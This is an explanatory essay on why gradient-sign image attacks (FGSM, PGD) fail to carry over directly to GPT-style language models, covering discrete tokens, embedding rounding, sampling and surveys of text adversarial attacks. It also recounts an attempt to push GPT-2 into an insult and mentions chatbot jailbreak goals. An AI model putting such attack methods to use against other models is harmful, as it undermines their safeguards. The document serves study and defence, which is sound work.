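# Why gradient-based image attacks such as the fast gradient sign method do not carry over directly to language models

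## What the fast gradient sign method assumes, and how a GPT-style model handles text

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes an image so slightly that people see no difference, yet causes a neural network that classified the original correctly to get the changed copy wrong. The method needs a single gradient, which is a list of the rates at which the network's error grows as each number in the input grows. GPT-style language models, which continue a text one piece at a time, are also neural networks trained with gradients, but FGSM does not carry over to them directly, for two reasons. Text enters the model in whole units that cannot be changed by a small step, and the model picks each unit it writes by sampling, which blocks the gradient.

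### One step along the gradient

Goodfellow's broad definition of an adversarial example, as *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) gives it, covers any input that an attacker has "intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake". Work on images mostly uses something narrower. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, write it formally. Let h be a classifier and x an input to which h gives the correct label y. Then x′ is an adversarial example if

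h(x′) ≠ y and ρ(x, x′) ≤ ε,

where ρ is a distance that stands in for what people can perceive and ε is a small limit. For images ρ is often the max norm, the largest change to any single pixel value. Under that norm an attacker may change every pixel at once, provided that no pixel changes by more than ε.

FGSM is a white-box attack: the attacker can read the model's weights and compute its gradients. The quantity to differentiate is the loss L(x, y), usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label, so a confident correct answer has a loss near zero. During training the developer holds the images fixed and adjusts the weights to bring the loss down. The attacker holds the weights fixed and adjusts the image to push the loss up:

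x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The sign function throws away the size of each gradient entry and keeps only its direction, so every pixel value moves by exactly ε (except where its gradient happens to be zero), up where an increase raises the loss and down where a decrease does. The reason for discarding the sizes is a short piece of calculus. Write g for the gradient and η for the change to the image. If the loss were linear near x, then

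L(x + η) = L(x) + g₁η₁ + g₂η₂ + … + gₙηₙ.

Each term is largest when ηᵢ = ε·sign(gᵢ), regardless of the other terms. The largest total gain within the limit is therefore ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries. This gain is a first-order estimate, based only on the gradient at the current input. As Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) point out in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, the problem has a closed-form solution that requires one backward pass through the network.

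An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer c lowers the loss for c, and the plus becomes a minus:

x′ = x − ε·sign(∇ₓL(x, c))

The targeted form matters on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs with a very large number of classes, because an untargeted attack may only change the label from one breed of sled dog to another. Kurakin and his co-authors instead targeted the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability, which produces errors such as labelling a dog an aeroplane.

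### Why many tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and his co-authors used a single linear unit, which computes the weighted sum wᵀx of its inputs, to explain why a change too small to see can matter. Adding a change η to the input changes the sum by wᵀη. If η = ε·sign(w), every term in wᵀη is positive, and the sum grows by εmn, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of a weight. The effect of η therefore grows in proportion to n, while its max norm stays at ε.

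A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 numbers. If, for illustration, every weight has size 0.01 and ε is 0.007, the aligned change moves the sum by about 10.5. Changes of the same size with random signs would mostly cancel out, typically moving the sum by about 0.03. This is why random noise works poorly both as an attack and as training against one. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with random noise of size ε on every pixel, and it still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM images. Training on FGSM images reduced the error to 17.9%.

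For logistic regression, a classifier with one linear unit, the method is exact. A logistic regression model trained to tell 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on clean digits and 99% on FGSM digits, with ε at a quarter of the pixel range. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" defends this large ε on the ground that MNIST pixels are nearly all ink or no ink, so people can still read the digits easily. Deep networks are not linear, but designers build them largely from linear or nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. At the same ε, an ordinary maxout network misclassified 89.4% of the images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its mistakes.

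The best-known demonstration uses a photograph of a panda. GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google, labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the FGSM version "gibbon" with 99.3%, according to the radiology overview *Convolutional neural networks*. The change had an ε of 0.007, which Goodfellow and his co-authors say corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet converts pixels to real numbers. The 2018 comparison of machine and human vision describes the change as too small for a standard 8-bit PNG file to store.

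Whether linearity explains adversarial examples is disputed. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) lists two rival accounts: that adversarial examples sit in rare pockets of the input space, and that networks rely on features that predict the label well but are easily disrupted. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear account by dividing the path from an image to its FGSM counterpart into stretches on which the network is exactly linear. The two images lay on different stretches, and the path in the FGSM direction was markedly less linear than paths in random directions. The paper concluded that the fundamental assumption of the linear explanation is false. This counts against the explanation more than against the method, because the attacker only needs the loss to rise, and it can rise along the whole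 path even if it bends many times.

### Repeating the step

If the loss bends, the obvious remedy is to take shorter steps and recompute the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, call this projected gradient descent (PGD) and treat FGSM as its one-step version:

xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + α·sign(∇ₓL(xₖ, y)))

Here α is the length of one small step, and Π is the projection, which returns the image to the set of allowed inputs whenever a step leaves it. Under the max norm, the projection simply moves any pixel value more than ε from the original to the nearest permitted value.

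In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) measured how much repeating the gradient step strengthens the attack. On ImageNet, plain FGSM produced an error rate of 63% to 69% for ε between 2 and 32 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. Their normally trained classifier was about 78% accurate on clean images, and the table gives its accuracy under three other attacks.

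| Attack | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step towards the least likely class | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| Repeated steps towards the least likely class | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Repeated steps away from the true class | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |

With the same target, repeating the step gains the attacker fewer than eight percentage points at ε = 2 and almost thirty at ε = 16. One would expect this if the first-order estimate is good over a short distance and poor over a long one. Repetition cannot be credited with everything, since repeated steps without a target (last row) did hardly better than one step with a target.

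PGD climbs to a local maximum of the loss, so depending on where it starts, it might miss a much higher one nearby. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do significantly better than PGD. The conjecture is based on experiments with small image classifiers, and they acknowledge that isolated higher maxima may exist.

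### Four assumptions

Both FGSM and PGD rest on four assumptions, which are easy to overlook because images satisfy them so comfortably.

1. Every small change to the input is itself a legal input. Strictly this is an idealisation even for images, since a stored picture holds whole numbers from 0 to 255 and the panda's change may be too fine for an ordinary file. But the grid is so fine that little depends on it. In both of their papers Kurakin and his co-authors moved each pixel value by exactly 1 per step, and their attacks worked. At the ends of the range the attacker can clip, an option that the software in the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) provides.

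2. The loss is a differentiable function of the input. Between the pixels and the loss an image classifier performs only operations that backpropagation can handle, so the attacker can compute how a change in any pixel affects the final number. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack*, observe that most research on adversarial attacks has dealt with differentiable models whose inputs are continuous, which is this assumption and the one about legal inputs taken together.

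3. The loss is roughly linear over the step. FGSM needs this over the whole distance ε. PGD needs it only over the much shorter distance α, because it computes a fresh gradient each time.

4. People do not notice a small step. Nothing in the formula guarantees this; the max norm is a stand-in for human perception. On ImageNet it is a decent one up to about ε = 16, where Kurakin and his co-authors describe the change as small noise, if people perceive it at all. At 128 the single-step method drives accuracy almost to zero, but by then people cannot recognise the picture either. Mądry and his co-authors chose the same norm and called for better measures of perceptual similarity.

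Whether these assumptions hold for text is a question of method transfer, which means applying an image attack method to text. This differs from cross-model transfer, which means reusing one adversarial input against a second model.

### A sentence on its way through a GPT-style model

A GPT-style model might be given the text "My grandma makes the best apple", the start of an example sentence from *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022). A program called a tokeniser first splits the text into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed list called the vocabulary. The full sentence, which ends with "pie", would be 36 tokens if each character were a token and 7 if each word were. Current models use a scheme in between, in which common words often have their own token and rarer words are split into fragments such as "cious" or "ing". The vocabulary also includes single characters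 so that the model can express any word.

*Notes on the Mathematical Structure of GPT LLM Architectures* (Becker-Kahn, 2024) describes how the vocabulary of a model like GPT-3 is built. The procedure starts with very short strings of bytes as symbols. It finds the pair of neighbouring symbols that occurs most often in a body of text, then adds the merged pair to the vocabulary as a new symbol. It repeats these two steps until the vocabulary reaches its planned size, after which the vocabulary is fixed.

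Suppose that each of the six words is one token. Every token has a number, and the model's mathematics represents token number j as a one-hot vector: a list as long as the vocabulary, with a 1 in position j and 0 everywhere else. The model multiplies this vector v by its embedding matrix E, which has one column per token:

e = E·v

Since v contains a single 1, the product is column j of E. Phuong and Hutter describe the same operation as looking up a column, which is how software usually carries it out. The result e is the token's embedding, a list of real numbers much shorter than the vocabulary. Training sets the entries of E along with the model's other weights. Most designs also add a vector for the token's position, because otherwise the model could not distinguish "grandma makes" from "makes grandma".

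The six embeddings then pass through a stack of layers of two kinds. Attention layers combine information across positions, with a mask that keeps each position from drawing on later ones. Feedforward layers process each position separately. At the end the model multiplies the vector at the last position by another matrix, the unembedding, and obtains the logits, one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

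pᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ) / (exp(ℓ₁) + exp(ℓ₂) + … + exp(ℓ_V)),

where ℓᵢ is the logit of token i and V the size of the vocabulary. If the vocabulary held only "pie", "tart" and "juice", with logits 3, 1 and 0, the probabilities would be about 84%, 11% and 4%.

So far the model has produced only probabilities. The sampling step now chooses one token, either at random according to those probabilities or by taking the most probable. If it chooses "pie", the model appends "pie" to the six tokens it already has and runs again on all seven to get probabilities for the next token. This process is called autoregressive generation. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (2026) describes the random version as a loop that draws a token from the distribution given the prompt and the output so far, stops if it is the special end token, and otherwise appends it and draws again. A reply of 200 tokens takes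 about 200 runs of the model, and the input to each run after the first includes the tokens already chosen.

From the embeddings to the probabilities, a GPT-style model is the same kind of function as an image classifier, mapping real numbers to probabilities through differentiable operations. But an image classifier takes in pixel values, which an attacker can shift slightly, while a GPT-style model takes in tokens from a fixed list and looks up the real numbers that represent them. The attacker can compute the loss directly from an image classifier's probabilities. A GPT-style model uses its probabilities to sample a token, then feeds that token back in and repeats the process, so the text an attacker cares about exists only after many samples.

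## Discrete input: the gradient exists, but no small legal step does

A GPT-style model represents each token as a number, a one-hot vector and an embedding, and only the number lacks a useful gradient. An attacker who has the weights can differentiate the loss with respect to an embedding just as with respect to a pixel. The common explanation that FGSM fails on text because text is discrete and has no gradient is therefore only partly right. The gradient exists, but a step along it usually leads to a point where there is no token. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Elephant in the Room*, give this as the reason why gradient methods do not apply to text directly: "perturbed word embeddings do not necessarily map to valid words".

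### Token numbers, one-hot vectors and embeddings

The description of FGSM that accompanies StacklokLabs' *FGSM LLM Attack*, a public script for testing language models, would apply equally well to images because it refers only to the gradient with respect to "the input". How FGSM applies to a language model depends on what "the input" means. Text reaches the model's software as a list of token numbers, which are easily mistaken for the equivalent of pixels.

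Suppose a token has the number 500. The model uses this number only to pick out column 500 of the embedding matrix. There is no column 500.1, so the loss is undefined between whole numbers and has no derivative with respect to the token number. PyTorch, the library that the script uses, does not compute gradients with respect to whole numbers. An attacker could take a sign from another gradient, such as that of the embedding, and add ε times that sign to the token number. If the software then rounds to the nearest whole number, any ε below 0.5 gives back token 500. If it cuts off the decimals instead, 499.9 becomes 499, so even the smallest step down produces a different token.

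Token 499 is also no more similar to token 500 than any other token is. When a merging procedure builds the vocabulary, the numbers largely follow the order in which it adds the tokens, and neighbours are usually unrelated pieces of text. A developer could shuffle the numbers and rearrange the embedding and unembedding matrices to match, and the model would compute exactly the same probabilities for every text. A slope measured along the token numbers would change with the shuffle, so it cannot be a property of the model.

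Embeddings are different. The model is differentiable from the embeddings onwards, so for an embedding e the gradient g = ∇ₑL exists and one backward pass delivers it. The one-hot vector v has a gradient too. Since e = E·v, the chain rule gives

∇ᵥL = Eᵀg,

with one entry for every token in the vocabulary, including those that do not occur in the text. (Some later attacks use these entries to score possible replacements.) To define this gradient the attacker treats the entries of v as real numbers, although in an actual text they are only ever 0 or 1.

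FGSM runs on embeddings with its formula unchanged. *On Adversarial Examples for Text Classification by Perturbing Latent Representations* (2024) adds ε·sign(∇L) to a text's embedding vectors in a single step, then produces tokens again with a decoder, a network trained to rebuild text from such vectors. In *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) had already perturbed embeddings instead of one-hot vectors, because they considered small changes to many entries of a one-hot vector inappropriate. They wanted to train a better text classifier, so they never had to turn a perturbed embedding back into a word. Their classifier achieved state-of-the-art results on several benchmarks of the time, so gradients with respect to embeddings are evidently informative. But an attacker who can only submit text has to convert the perturbed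 embeddings back into tokens.

### A vocabulary of four tokens

A very small example shows what happens on the way back. Let the vocabulary hold four tokens, with embeddings of two numbers each:

a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1), c = (−1, 1.5), d = (1.5, −1).

The attacker wants to lower the loss

L(u, v) = (u − 0.5)² + (v − 1)²,

where u and v are now the two coordinates of the embedding. The loss is a bowl whose lowest point, (0.5, 1), belongs to no token. The four tokens have losses of 1.25, 0.25, 2.5 and 5, so the best choice is b. The text currently contains a, where the gradient is (1, −2). A targeted FGSM step subtracts ε·sign(1, −2) = (ε, −ε), which leads to the point (1 − ε, ε). The attacker then rounds to the token whose embedding is nearest in a straight line.

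| ε | Point reached | Loss at that point | Nearest token | Loss of that token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.97 | a | 1.25 |
| 0.6 | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.17 | b | 0.25 |
| 1.5 | (−0.5, 1.5) | 1.25 | c | 2.5 |

With ε = 0.1, the step lowers the loss from 1.25 to 0.97, but the nearest token is still a, so rounding cancels the whole gain. With ε = 0.6, the attack succeeds. The step reaches a point with a loss of 0.17, and rounding to the token b raises the loss only to 0.25. With ε = 1.5, the step overshoots and rounding gives c, which has twice the loss of the original token.

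The loss after rounding is a step function of ε. It stays at 1.25 until ε = 0.5, drops to 0.25, and jumps to 2.5 at about ε = 1.42. The gradient at a doesn't show where these steps occur, because that depends on where the other tokens are. An image attacker can start with a tiny ε and increase it until the classifier errs, seeing the loss change along the way. Here the attacker sees no change in the loss until ε reaches 0.5.

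*Adversarial NLP examples with Fast Gradient Sign Method*, a 2020 blog post, tried the same procedure on the small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The author started with a friendly greeting and looked for a similar text that would make the model reply with a two-word insult. The program computed the loss of the insult, subtracted ε times the sign of the gradient from the embeddings, and replaced each result with the token closest to it by cosine distance, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. The post shows altered inputs at ε = 0.7 and ε = 0.8. The author remarks that ε "ended up being pretty high" because the embeddings had to change enough to become other words. The model apparently never produced the insult itself, since the author jokingly asks whether its reply might be a gentle way of putting it.

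The post uses only one greeting and one target, so it gives no success rate. Its values are close to the 0.6 of the four-token example by coincidence, because ε is meaningful only relative to the distances between a model's embeddings. For the same reason, 0.7 is not comparable to the panda's 0.007. The post does illustrate that a step too short to reach another token leaves the text unchanged.

### The nearest legal input is far away

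FGSM's first assumption is that every small change to the input produces another legal input. This is nearly true for stored images but false for tokens. The token nearest to a is d, about 1.12 away, but switching to it raises the loss from 1.25 to 5, so an attacker who insisted on the smallest possible change would pick the worst token in the vocabulary.

The problem is clearer in one-hot form. For the token a, the gradient Eᵀg is (1, −2, −4, 3.5), and a targeted step with ε = 0.1 turns (1, 0, 0, 0) into (0.9, 0.1, 0.1, −0.1), which is not a token. Replacing one token with another changes one entry from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, so every replacement has size exactly 1 under the max norm. An ε below 1 therefore rules out every replacement and an ε of 1 allows them all, which means no value of ε allows a synonym while excluding an unrelated word.

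Rounding also prevents many tiny changes from adding up, which is what made FGSM strong on images. A long prompt has plenty of coordinates, since each token's embedding has hundreds or thousands of numbers, and tiny changes to all of them can lower the loss considerably. But the attacker has to round each token separately, and any embedding that has not moved most of the way to another token returns to where it started, so its contribution to lowering the loss disappears.

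Raising ε enough to change one token is likely to change many. FGSM moves every coordinate by the same amount, except those with a zero gradient, so every embedding in the text otherwise moves the same distance. According to *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* (2021), searching for the nearest word to each perturbed embedding treats all tokens as equally vulnerable and produces "word-salad outputs".

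Xu and colleagues measured how badly these attacks garble the text. They attacked classifiers that label restaurant reviews as positive or negative, using FGSM-style steps on the embeddings followed by a search for the nearest words. They tuned each attack to bring the classifier's accuracy to roughly the same level, then computed BLEU, a measure of word overlap with the original review, where 100 means identical. The table gives their results for a recurrent classifier that was 96.8% accurate on unaltered reviews of up to 50 tokens. HotFlip, the comparison attack, uses gradients to choose individual words to swap.

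| Attack | Mild: accuracy, BLEU | Medium: accuracy, BLEU | Strong: accuracy, BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of the gradient, then nearest words | 93.0%, 34.6 | 88.7%, 15.4 | 72.7%, 2.7 |
| Gradient without the sign, then nearest words | 93.4%, 29.1 | 83.9%, 7.6 | 77.8%, 4.6 |
| HotFlip | 92.5%, 92.6 | 80.3%, 85.6 | 75.3%, 80.0 |

At the strong setting, almost nothing of the original review is left (a BLEU of 2.7), yet the classifier still gets most reviews right. HotFlip results in a similar accuracy while keeping most of the words. Leaving out the sign function makes little difference, so the problem is not that FGSM discards the sizes of the gradient entries. Both gradient attacks did better against a convolutional classifier at the mild setting (a BLEU of 65.9 for the version with the sign), so the damage depends partly on the model under attack. But HotFlip uses the same gradients and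 keeps the text largely intact, because it substitutes only real words and changes few of them.

### The legal step is longer than the gradient's reach

FGSM also relies on the loss being roughly linear over the step. An image attacker can ensure this by taking shorter steps, but tokens are too far apart in embedding space to allow that.

In the four-token example, the first-order estimate predicts that a step of size ε lowers the loss by 3ε, because the absolute gradient entries, 1 and 2, add up to 3. At ε = 0.1 it predicts a loss of 0.95, close to the true value of 0.97. At ε = 0.6 it predicts −0.55, which is impossible for a sum of squares, and at ε = 1.5 it predicts −3.25, while the true loss is back at 1.25. The estimate is accurate only for steps too small to change the nearest token, which changes at ε = 0.5, where the predicted loss is already negative. A real model's loss may curve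 less sharply, but the estimate still has to hold over the whole distance to the next token, which the attacker cannot change.

PGD has the same problem, because for text it must project back to the tokens themselves. With steps of 0.1, PGD moves from a to (0.9, 0.1), projects back to a, computes the same gradient again, and keeps repeating this. The attacker can postpone the projection until the end, but is then optimising mixtures of tokens or other points that correspond to no text.

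Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, ran two experiments, one of which used real numbers instead of tokens. They trained a small recurrent network to map one sequence of real numbers to another, then used its derivatives to find inputs that had a large effect on the outputs they wanted to change and little effect on the rest. Substantial changes to two input values were enough to shift the two chosen output values. They show this for a single example and leave measurement to later work. Still, the method can evidently work on a network that reads sequences, as long as its inputs are continuous. They also write that FGSM applies to recurrent networks if the loss is differentiable and the inputs are "continuous-valued". Their other experiment used words, so they had to devise a different method for it.

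### What would count as a small change to a sentence?

The fourth assumption was that people do not notice a small step. The max norm is a passable measure of how noticeable a change to an image is, but text has no obvious equivalent.

The simplest way to measure a change to a text is to count the altered words. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts*, object that two edits with the same count can have quite different effects, because one may replace a word with a similar one and the other with its opposite. Readers can also see any altered word, whereas they wouldn't notice that a pixel is one shade lighter. Xu and colleagues point out that inserting "not" reverses the sentiment of a sentence, and that without some further rule, attacking a sentiment classifier would be trivial, since replacing "amazing" with "awful" changes its answer. That new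 answer would be correct, but an adversarial example is supposed to cause a mistake, and a changed answer is a mistake only if the correct answer has stayed the same.

They therefore set out four criteria for a good adversarial text: it fools the classifier, resembles the original, reads naturally, and keeps its original label. An image attacker only needs to check the first two, because a slightly altered photo of a panda still looks natural and still shows a panda.

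Words with related meanings often have nearby embeddings, but so do opposites, presumably because people use them in the same kinds of sentence. Yang and colleagues restricted one of their attacks on film reviews to replacement words within a fixed embedding distance of the original, to preserve the meaning. In one successful attack "loved" became "beloved", which is clumsy but clear. In another, a "fantastic" cast became an "unconvincing" one. The classifier's output changed from positive to negative in both cases, but the second change was arguably correct because the new word reversed the meaning.

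Their experiments with human readers show that this happens more than occasionally. Workers on a crowdsourcing site correctly classified 89.0% of the original reviews. They correctly classified 84.4% of the reviews altered by whichever of Yang and colleagues' attacks changed the fewest words (2.12 on average), and 80.7% of those altered by a version of FGSM that changed 9.2 words on average. So some of the altered texts misled people too, and attacks that succeed in this way are not evidence of a weakness peculiar to neural networks.

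Changing letters comes closer to the image case. When another of their attacks altered ten characters in each news item, human accuracy only fell from 93.3% to 91.2%, while the classifier's fell by 46%. Altering two words in each film review lowered human accuracy from 83.3% to 75.8% and the classifier's by 25%. The comparison is not clean because the texts and models differed, but it fits the experience that people easily read past misspellings. For a GPT-style model, however, a misspelling is not a small change. A common word may be a single token, and with one letter wrong the tokeniser may split it into several fragments with quite different embeddings. The text then has more tokens than before, so the attacker can no longer subtract the old embeddings from the new ones position by position, and must decide how to line the two texts up before measuring embedding distance.

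Automatic measures of quality can be unreliable too. Xu and colleagues first tried to score fluency with a BERT language model they had trained to judge whether sentences are acceptable, but it rated word salad as very acceptable. They also found that human judges considered HotFlip's altered reviews poor paraphrases even though the reviews scored high on word overlap, which can stay high when a text's meaning changes.

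How much the lack of a measure of small changes to text matters depends on the attack. Someone trying to get a review past a sentiment filter needs readers to still understand it in its original sense. Someone trying to get a forbidden answer from a chatbot has no such reader and can use gibberish if it works. Goodfellow's broad definition of an adversarial example covers this second case because it sets no limit on the distance from an original. The attacker then doesn't need a measure of smallness, but still has no small legal step to take along the gradient.

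### The first attacks on text

Papernot and colleagues attacked a recurrent network that labelled film reviews as positive or negative. Its dictionary had 10,000 words, each with an embedding of 128 numbers. Because "the set of legitimate word embeddings is finite", they kept FGSM's signs but dropped ε. For a chosen word in the review, they computed how the network's output would respond to changes in the word's embedding, and took the sign of each of the 128 entries to find the direction that would weaken the current label. They then searched the dictionary for the word whose difference from the original came closest to that pattern of signs, substituted it, and repeated the process with other words until the label changed.

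Every text produced along the way consists of real words, so each step is legal. By changing an average of 9.18 words in reviews averaging 71.06 words, the attack made the network misclassify all of its roughly 2,000 training reviews, which it had previously classified correctly. Without any attack, its accuracy on unseen reviews was 78.21%. One example replaces the first word of "I wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night" with "Excellent". A person would still read this as a complaint, though an oddly worded one. Papernot and colleagues concede that future work should deal with grammar and make the changes harder to notice.

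The rule ignores how far away a word is, and therefore whether the gradient is any guide to the loss there. In the four-token example, the desired pattern of signs from a is (−, +). Both b − a = (−1, 1) and c − a = (−2, 1.5) match it perfectly, so the rule ranks b and c equally, even though b lowers the loss to 0.25 and c raises it to 2.5. Perfect ties will be rarer with 128 coordinates, but the rule will still ignore distance.

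This may partly explain why the rule did poorly in later comparisons. Yang and colleagues applied it to randomly chosen words and rated its success as low. In their test with human readers, the version of FGSM that needed 9.2 changed words used the same rule but applied it to the words with the largest gradients. The attack that needed only 2.12 used no gradients. It blanked out each word in turn to see which ones the classifier relied on, then tried replacements for those words and kept the best. This requires many more runs of the model, but it measures the loss at real words instead of predicting it.

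Liang, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Text Classification Can be Fooled*, first applied FGSM directly to text. This changed the classifier's prediction but left the text unreadable, so they used only the size of the gradient, which indicates how strongly the classifier's output depends on each part of a text. The phrases with the largest gradients in texts of the target class suggested what to insert, and those in the text under attack showed where to edit. They then inserted, modified or removed pieces of text without following the gradient's direction.

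An attack relies much less on the gradient when it uses it only to find the parts of the text that matter, rather than to predict the loss at a distant token. Attackers can also find those parts without the gradient. For attackers without access to the weights, Liang and colleagues did this by covering up pieces of the text one at a time and observing how the classification changed.

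## Sampled output: why the gradient stops at the generated text

Even if an attacker could feed a GPT-style model any embeddings, so that discrete input was no longer an obstacle, FGSM would fail when the attacker's goal depends on the text the model writes. The same is true of a model that captions photographs, whose pixel input is nearly continuous. FGSM needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, but the model has to choose tokens before there is any text to compute a loss from. That choice breaks FGSM's second assumption, that the loss is a differentiable function of the input.

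### Sampling as a function

It is hard to say what the derivative of a random choice would be. The Gumbel-max trick makes the question precise by separating the random part of sampling from the part that depends on the model. Huijben, Kool and colleagues (2021), in *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions for Discrete Stochasticity*, describe it as a way to draw from a categorical distribution (a list of probabilities for a finite set of options) given its unnormalised log-probabilities. Logits are numbers of this kind. For each token i, the program draws a random number uᵢ between 0 and 1, turns it into Gumbel noise gᵢ, adds the noise to the logit, and takes the token with the largest sum:

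gᵢ = −log(−log uᵢ)

y = one_hot(argmaxᵢ(ℓᵢ + gᵢ))

Here argmax returns the position of the largest entry, and one_hot turns that position into a one-hot vector. Kusner and Hernández-Lobato write sampling in this form in *GANS for Sequences of Discrete Elements with the Gumbel-softmax Distribution* (2016). *Stochastic Beams and Where to Find Them* (2019) traces the trick to Gumbel's work of 1954.

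The trick reproduces the softmax probabilities exactly. If tᵢ = −log uᵢ, then ℓᵢ + gᵢ = −log(tᵢ / exp(ℓᵢ)), which is largest for the token with the smallest tᵢ / exp(ℓᵢ). Each tᵢ is distributed like the waiting time for an event that happens at random, on average once per unit of time. Dividing it by exp(ℓᵢ) gives the waiting time for an event that happens exp(ℓᵢ) times as often. The sampled token is the one whose event happens first. The probability of happening first is proportional to the event's rate, exp(ℓᵢ), so each token is sampled with its softmax probability. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) proves the same result using probability densities.

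Suppose a model answers a question with one of three tokens: "yes" with probability 0.2, "no" with probability 0.5 and "maybe" with probability 0.3. The natural logarithms of these probabilities can serve as the logits, because the softmax turns them back into the same probabilities. One draw of the noise might look like this.

| Token | Logit | Random number u | Gumbel noise | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
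| yes | −1.609 | 0.8 | 1.500 | −0.109 |
| no | −0.693 | 0.4 | 0.087 | −0.606 |
| maybe | −1.204 | 0.5 | 0.367 | −0.837 |

"Yes" has the largest sum, so the model answers "yes" this time, although it is the least probable of the three.

### The derivative is zero almost everywhere

With the three random numbers held fixed, "yes" leads "no" by about 0.496. Raising the logit of "no" by 0.001, 0.1 or 0.49 leaves the answer at "yes", and raising it by 0.5 switches the answer directly to "no". The derivative of the chosen token with respect to the logits is therefore zero except at an exact tie, where it is undefined.

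Suppose the attacker has a judge, meaning any program or person that gives the finished text a score. By the chain rule, the gradient of that score with respect to an embedding e in the prompt is a product of three factors:

∂score/∂e = ∂score/∂y · ∂y/∂ℓ · ∂ℓ/∂e

Backpropagation through the model gives the last factor, and backpropagation through the judge gives the first if the judge is a neural network. But the middle factor is zero, so the product is zero whatever the other two are. Since the sign of zero is zero, FGSM would add ε·0 to every coordinate and return the input unchanged. In practice, the attacker usually gets no gradient at all, because the software returns the sampled token as an integer and backpropagation cannot continue past that point.

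The gradient stops at the generated text because the sampled token changes in jumps, not because sampling is random. A program that outputs μ + σz, where z is random noise from a normal distribution, can still be differentiated. With z held fixed, raising μ by 0.001 raises the output by 0.001, so the derivative is 1. Differentiating with the noise held fixed is known as the reparametrisation trick. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) points out that the trick cannot give the derivative of an argmax with added noise, because the argmax is discontinuous. Sampling without Gumbel noise has the same problem. A program can instead draw one random number and find which token's share of the interval from 0 to 1 contains it. The shares shift smoothly as the logits change, but the token still changes only when a boundary passes the number.

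A longer reply has a margin like the 0.496 at every position, and the text changes once the attacker's step overcomes any of them. The smallest of 200 margins is likely to be small, so a slight change to the prompt's embeddings may well alter a long reply. Everything after the altered token may then change too, because each token depends on the ones before it. The score therefore jumps more often for long replies than for short ones, but it is just as flat between jumps.

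### Always taking the most probable token does not help

Many programs skip the noise and always take the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. This sets every gᵢ in the formula to zero, leaving only the argmax. The model in the example would keep answering "no" until the attacker raised the logit of "maybe" by about 0.51, or that of "yes" by about 0.92, relative to the logit of "no". *GANs for Sequence Modeling*, a blog post, notes that argmax is locally constant, so penalties for whole texts produced by greedy decoding cannot guide training.

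Greedy decoding is in one respect worse than random sampling for an attacker who wants a gradient. With random sampling, the average score over many runs is smooth. Greedy decoding gives only one reply per prompt, so the average is just that reply's score and has the same jumps.

### The expected score does have a gradient

Let the judge give "yes" a score of 1, "no" a score of 0 and "maybe" a score of 0.5. Any single answer earns one of these three numbers. The expected score, which is the average over endlessly many answers, is

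S = 0.2·1 + 0.5·0 + 0.3·0.5 = 0.35.

The scores are constants, and the probabilities are smooth functions of the logits, so S is differentiable. Raising logit i increases the probability of token i by pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) per unit and lowers that of every other token j by pᵢpⱼ. Collecting the terms gives

∂S/∂ℓᵢ = pᵢ(sᵢ − S),

where sᵢ is the judge's score for token i. A token that scores above the average gets a positive entry and one that scores below it gets a negative entry, each in proportion to the token's probability. For the three tokens the gradient is

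(0.2·0.65, 0.5·(−0.35), 0.3·0.15) = (0.13, −0.175, 0.045).

An FGSM step on the logits would work well here. With ε = 0.1 it raises the logits of "yes" and "maybe" by 0.1 and lowers that of "no" by 0.1. The first-order estimate predicts a new expected score of 0.385, and the true value is 0.3849. (The attacker controls the prompt and not the logits, but backpropagation carries the gradient from the logits back to the prompt's embeddings.)

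The average can have a slope even though every single draw is flat, because the slope comes entirely from the few draws where a small change in a logit switches the token. Suppose the attacker raises only the logit of "yes" by 0.1 and keeps the noise of 1,000 draws fixed. The token stays the same in about 984 draws. It switches from "no" to "yes" in about 10, which gains a full point each, and from "maybe" to "yes" in about 6, which gains half a point each. The total gain is about 13 points, or 0.013 per draw, which matches the 0.1·0.13 calculated from the gradient. The derivative of a single draw does not include these switches and is zero, so averaging the derivatives of any number of draws also gives zero.

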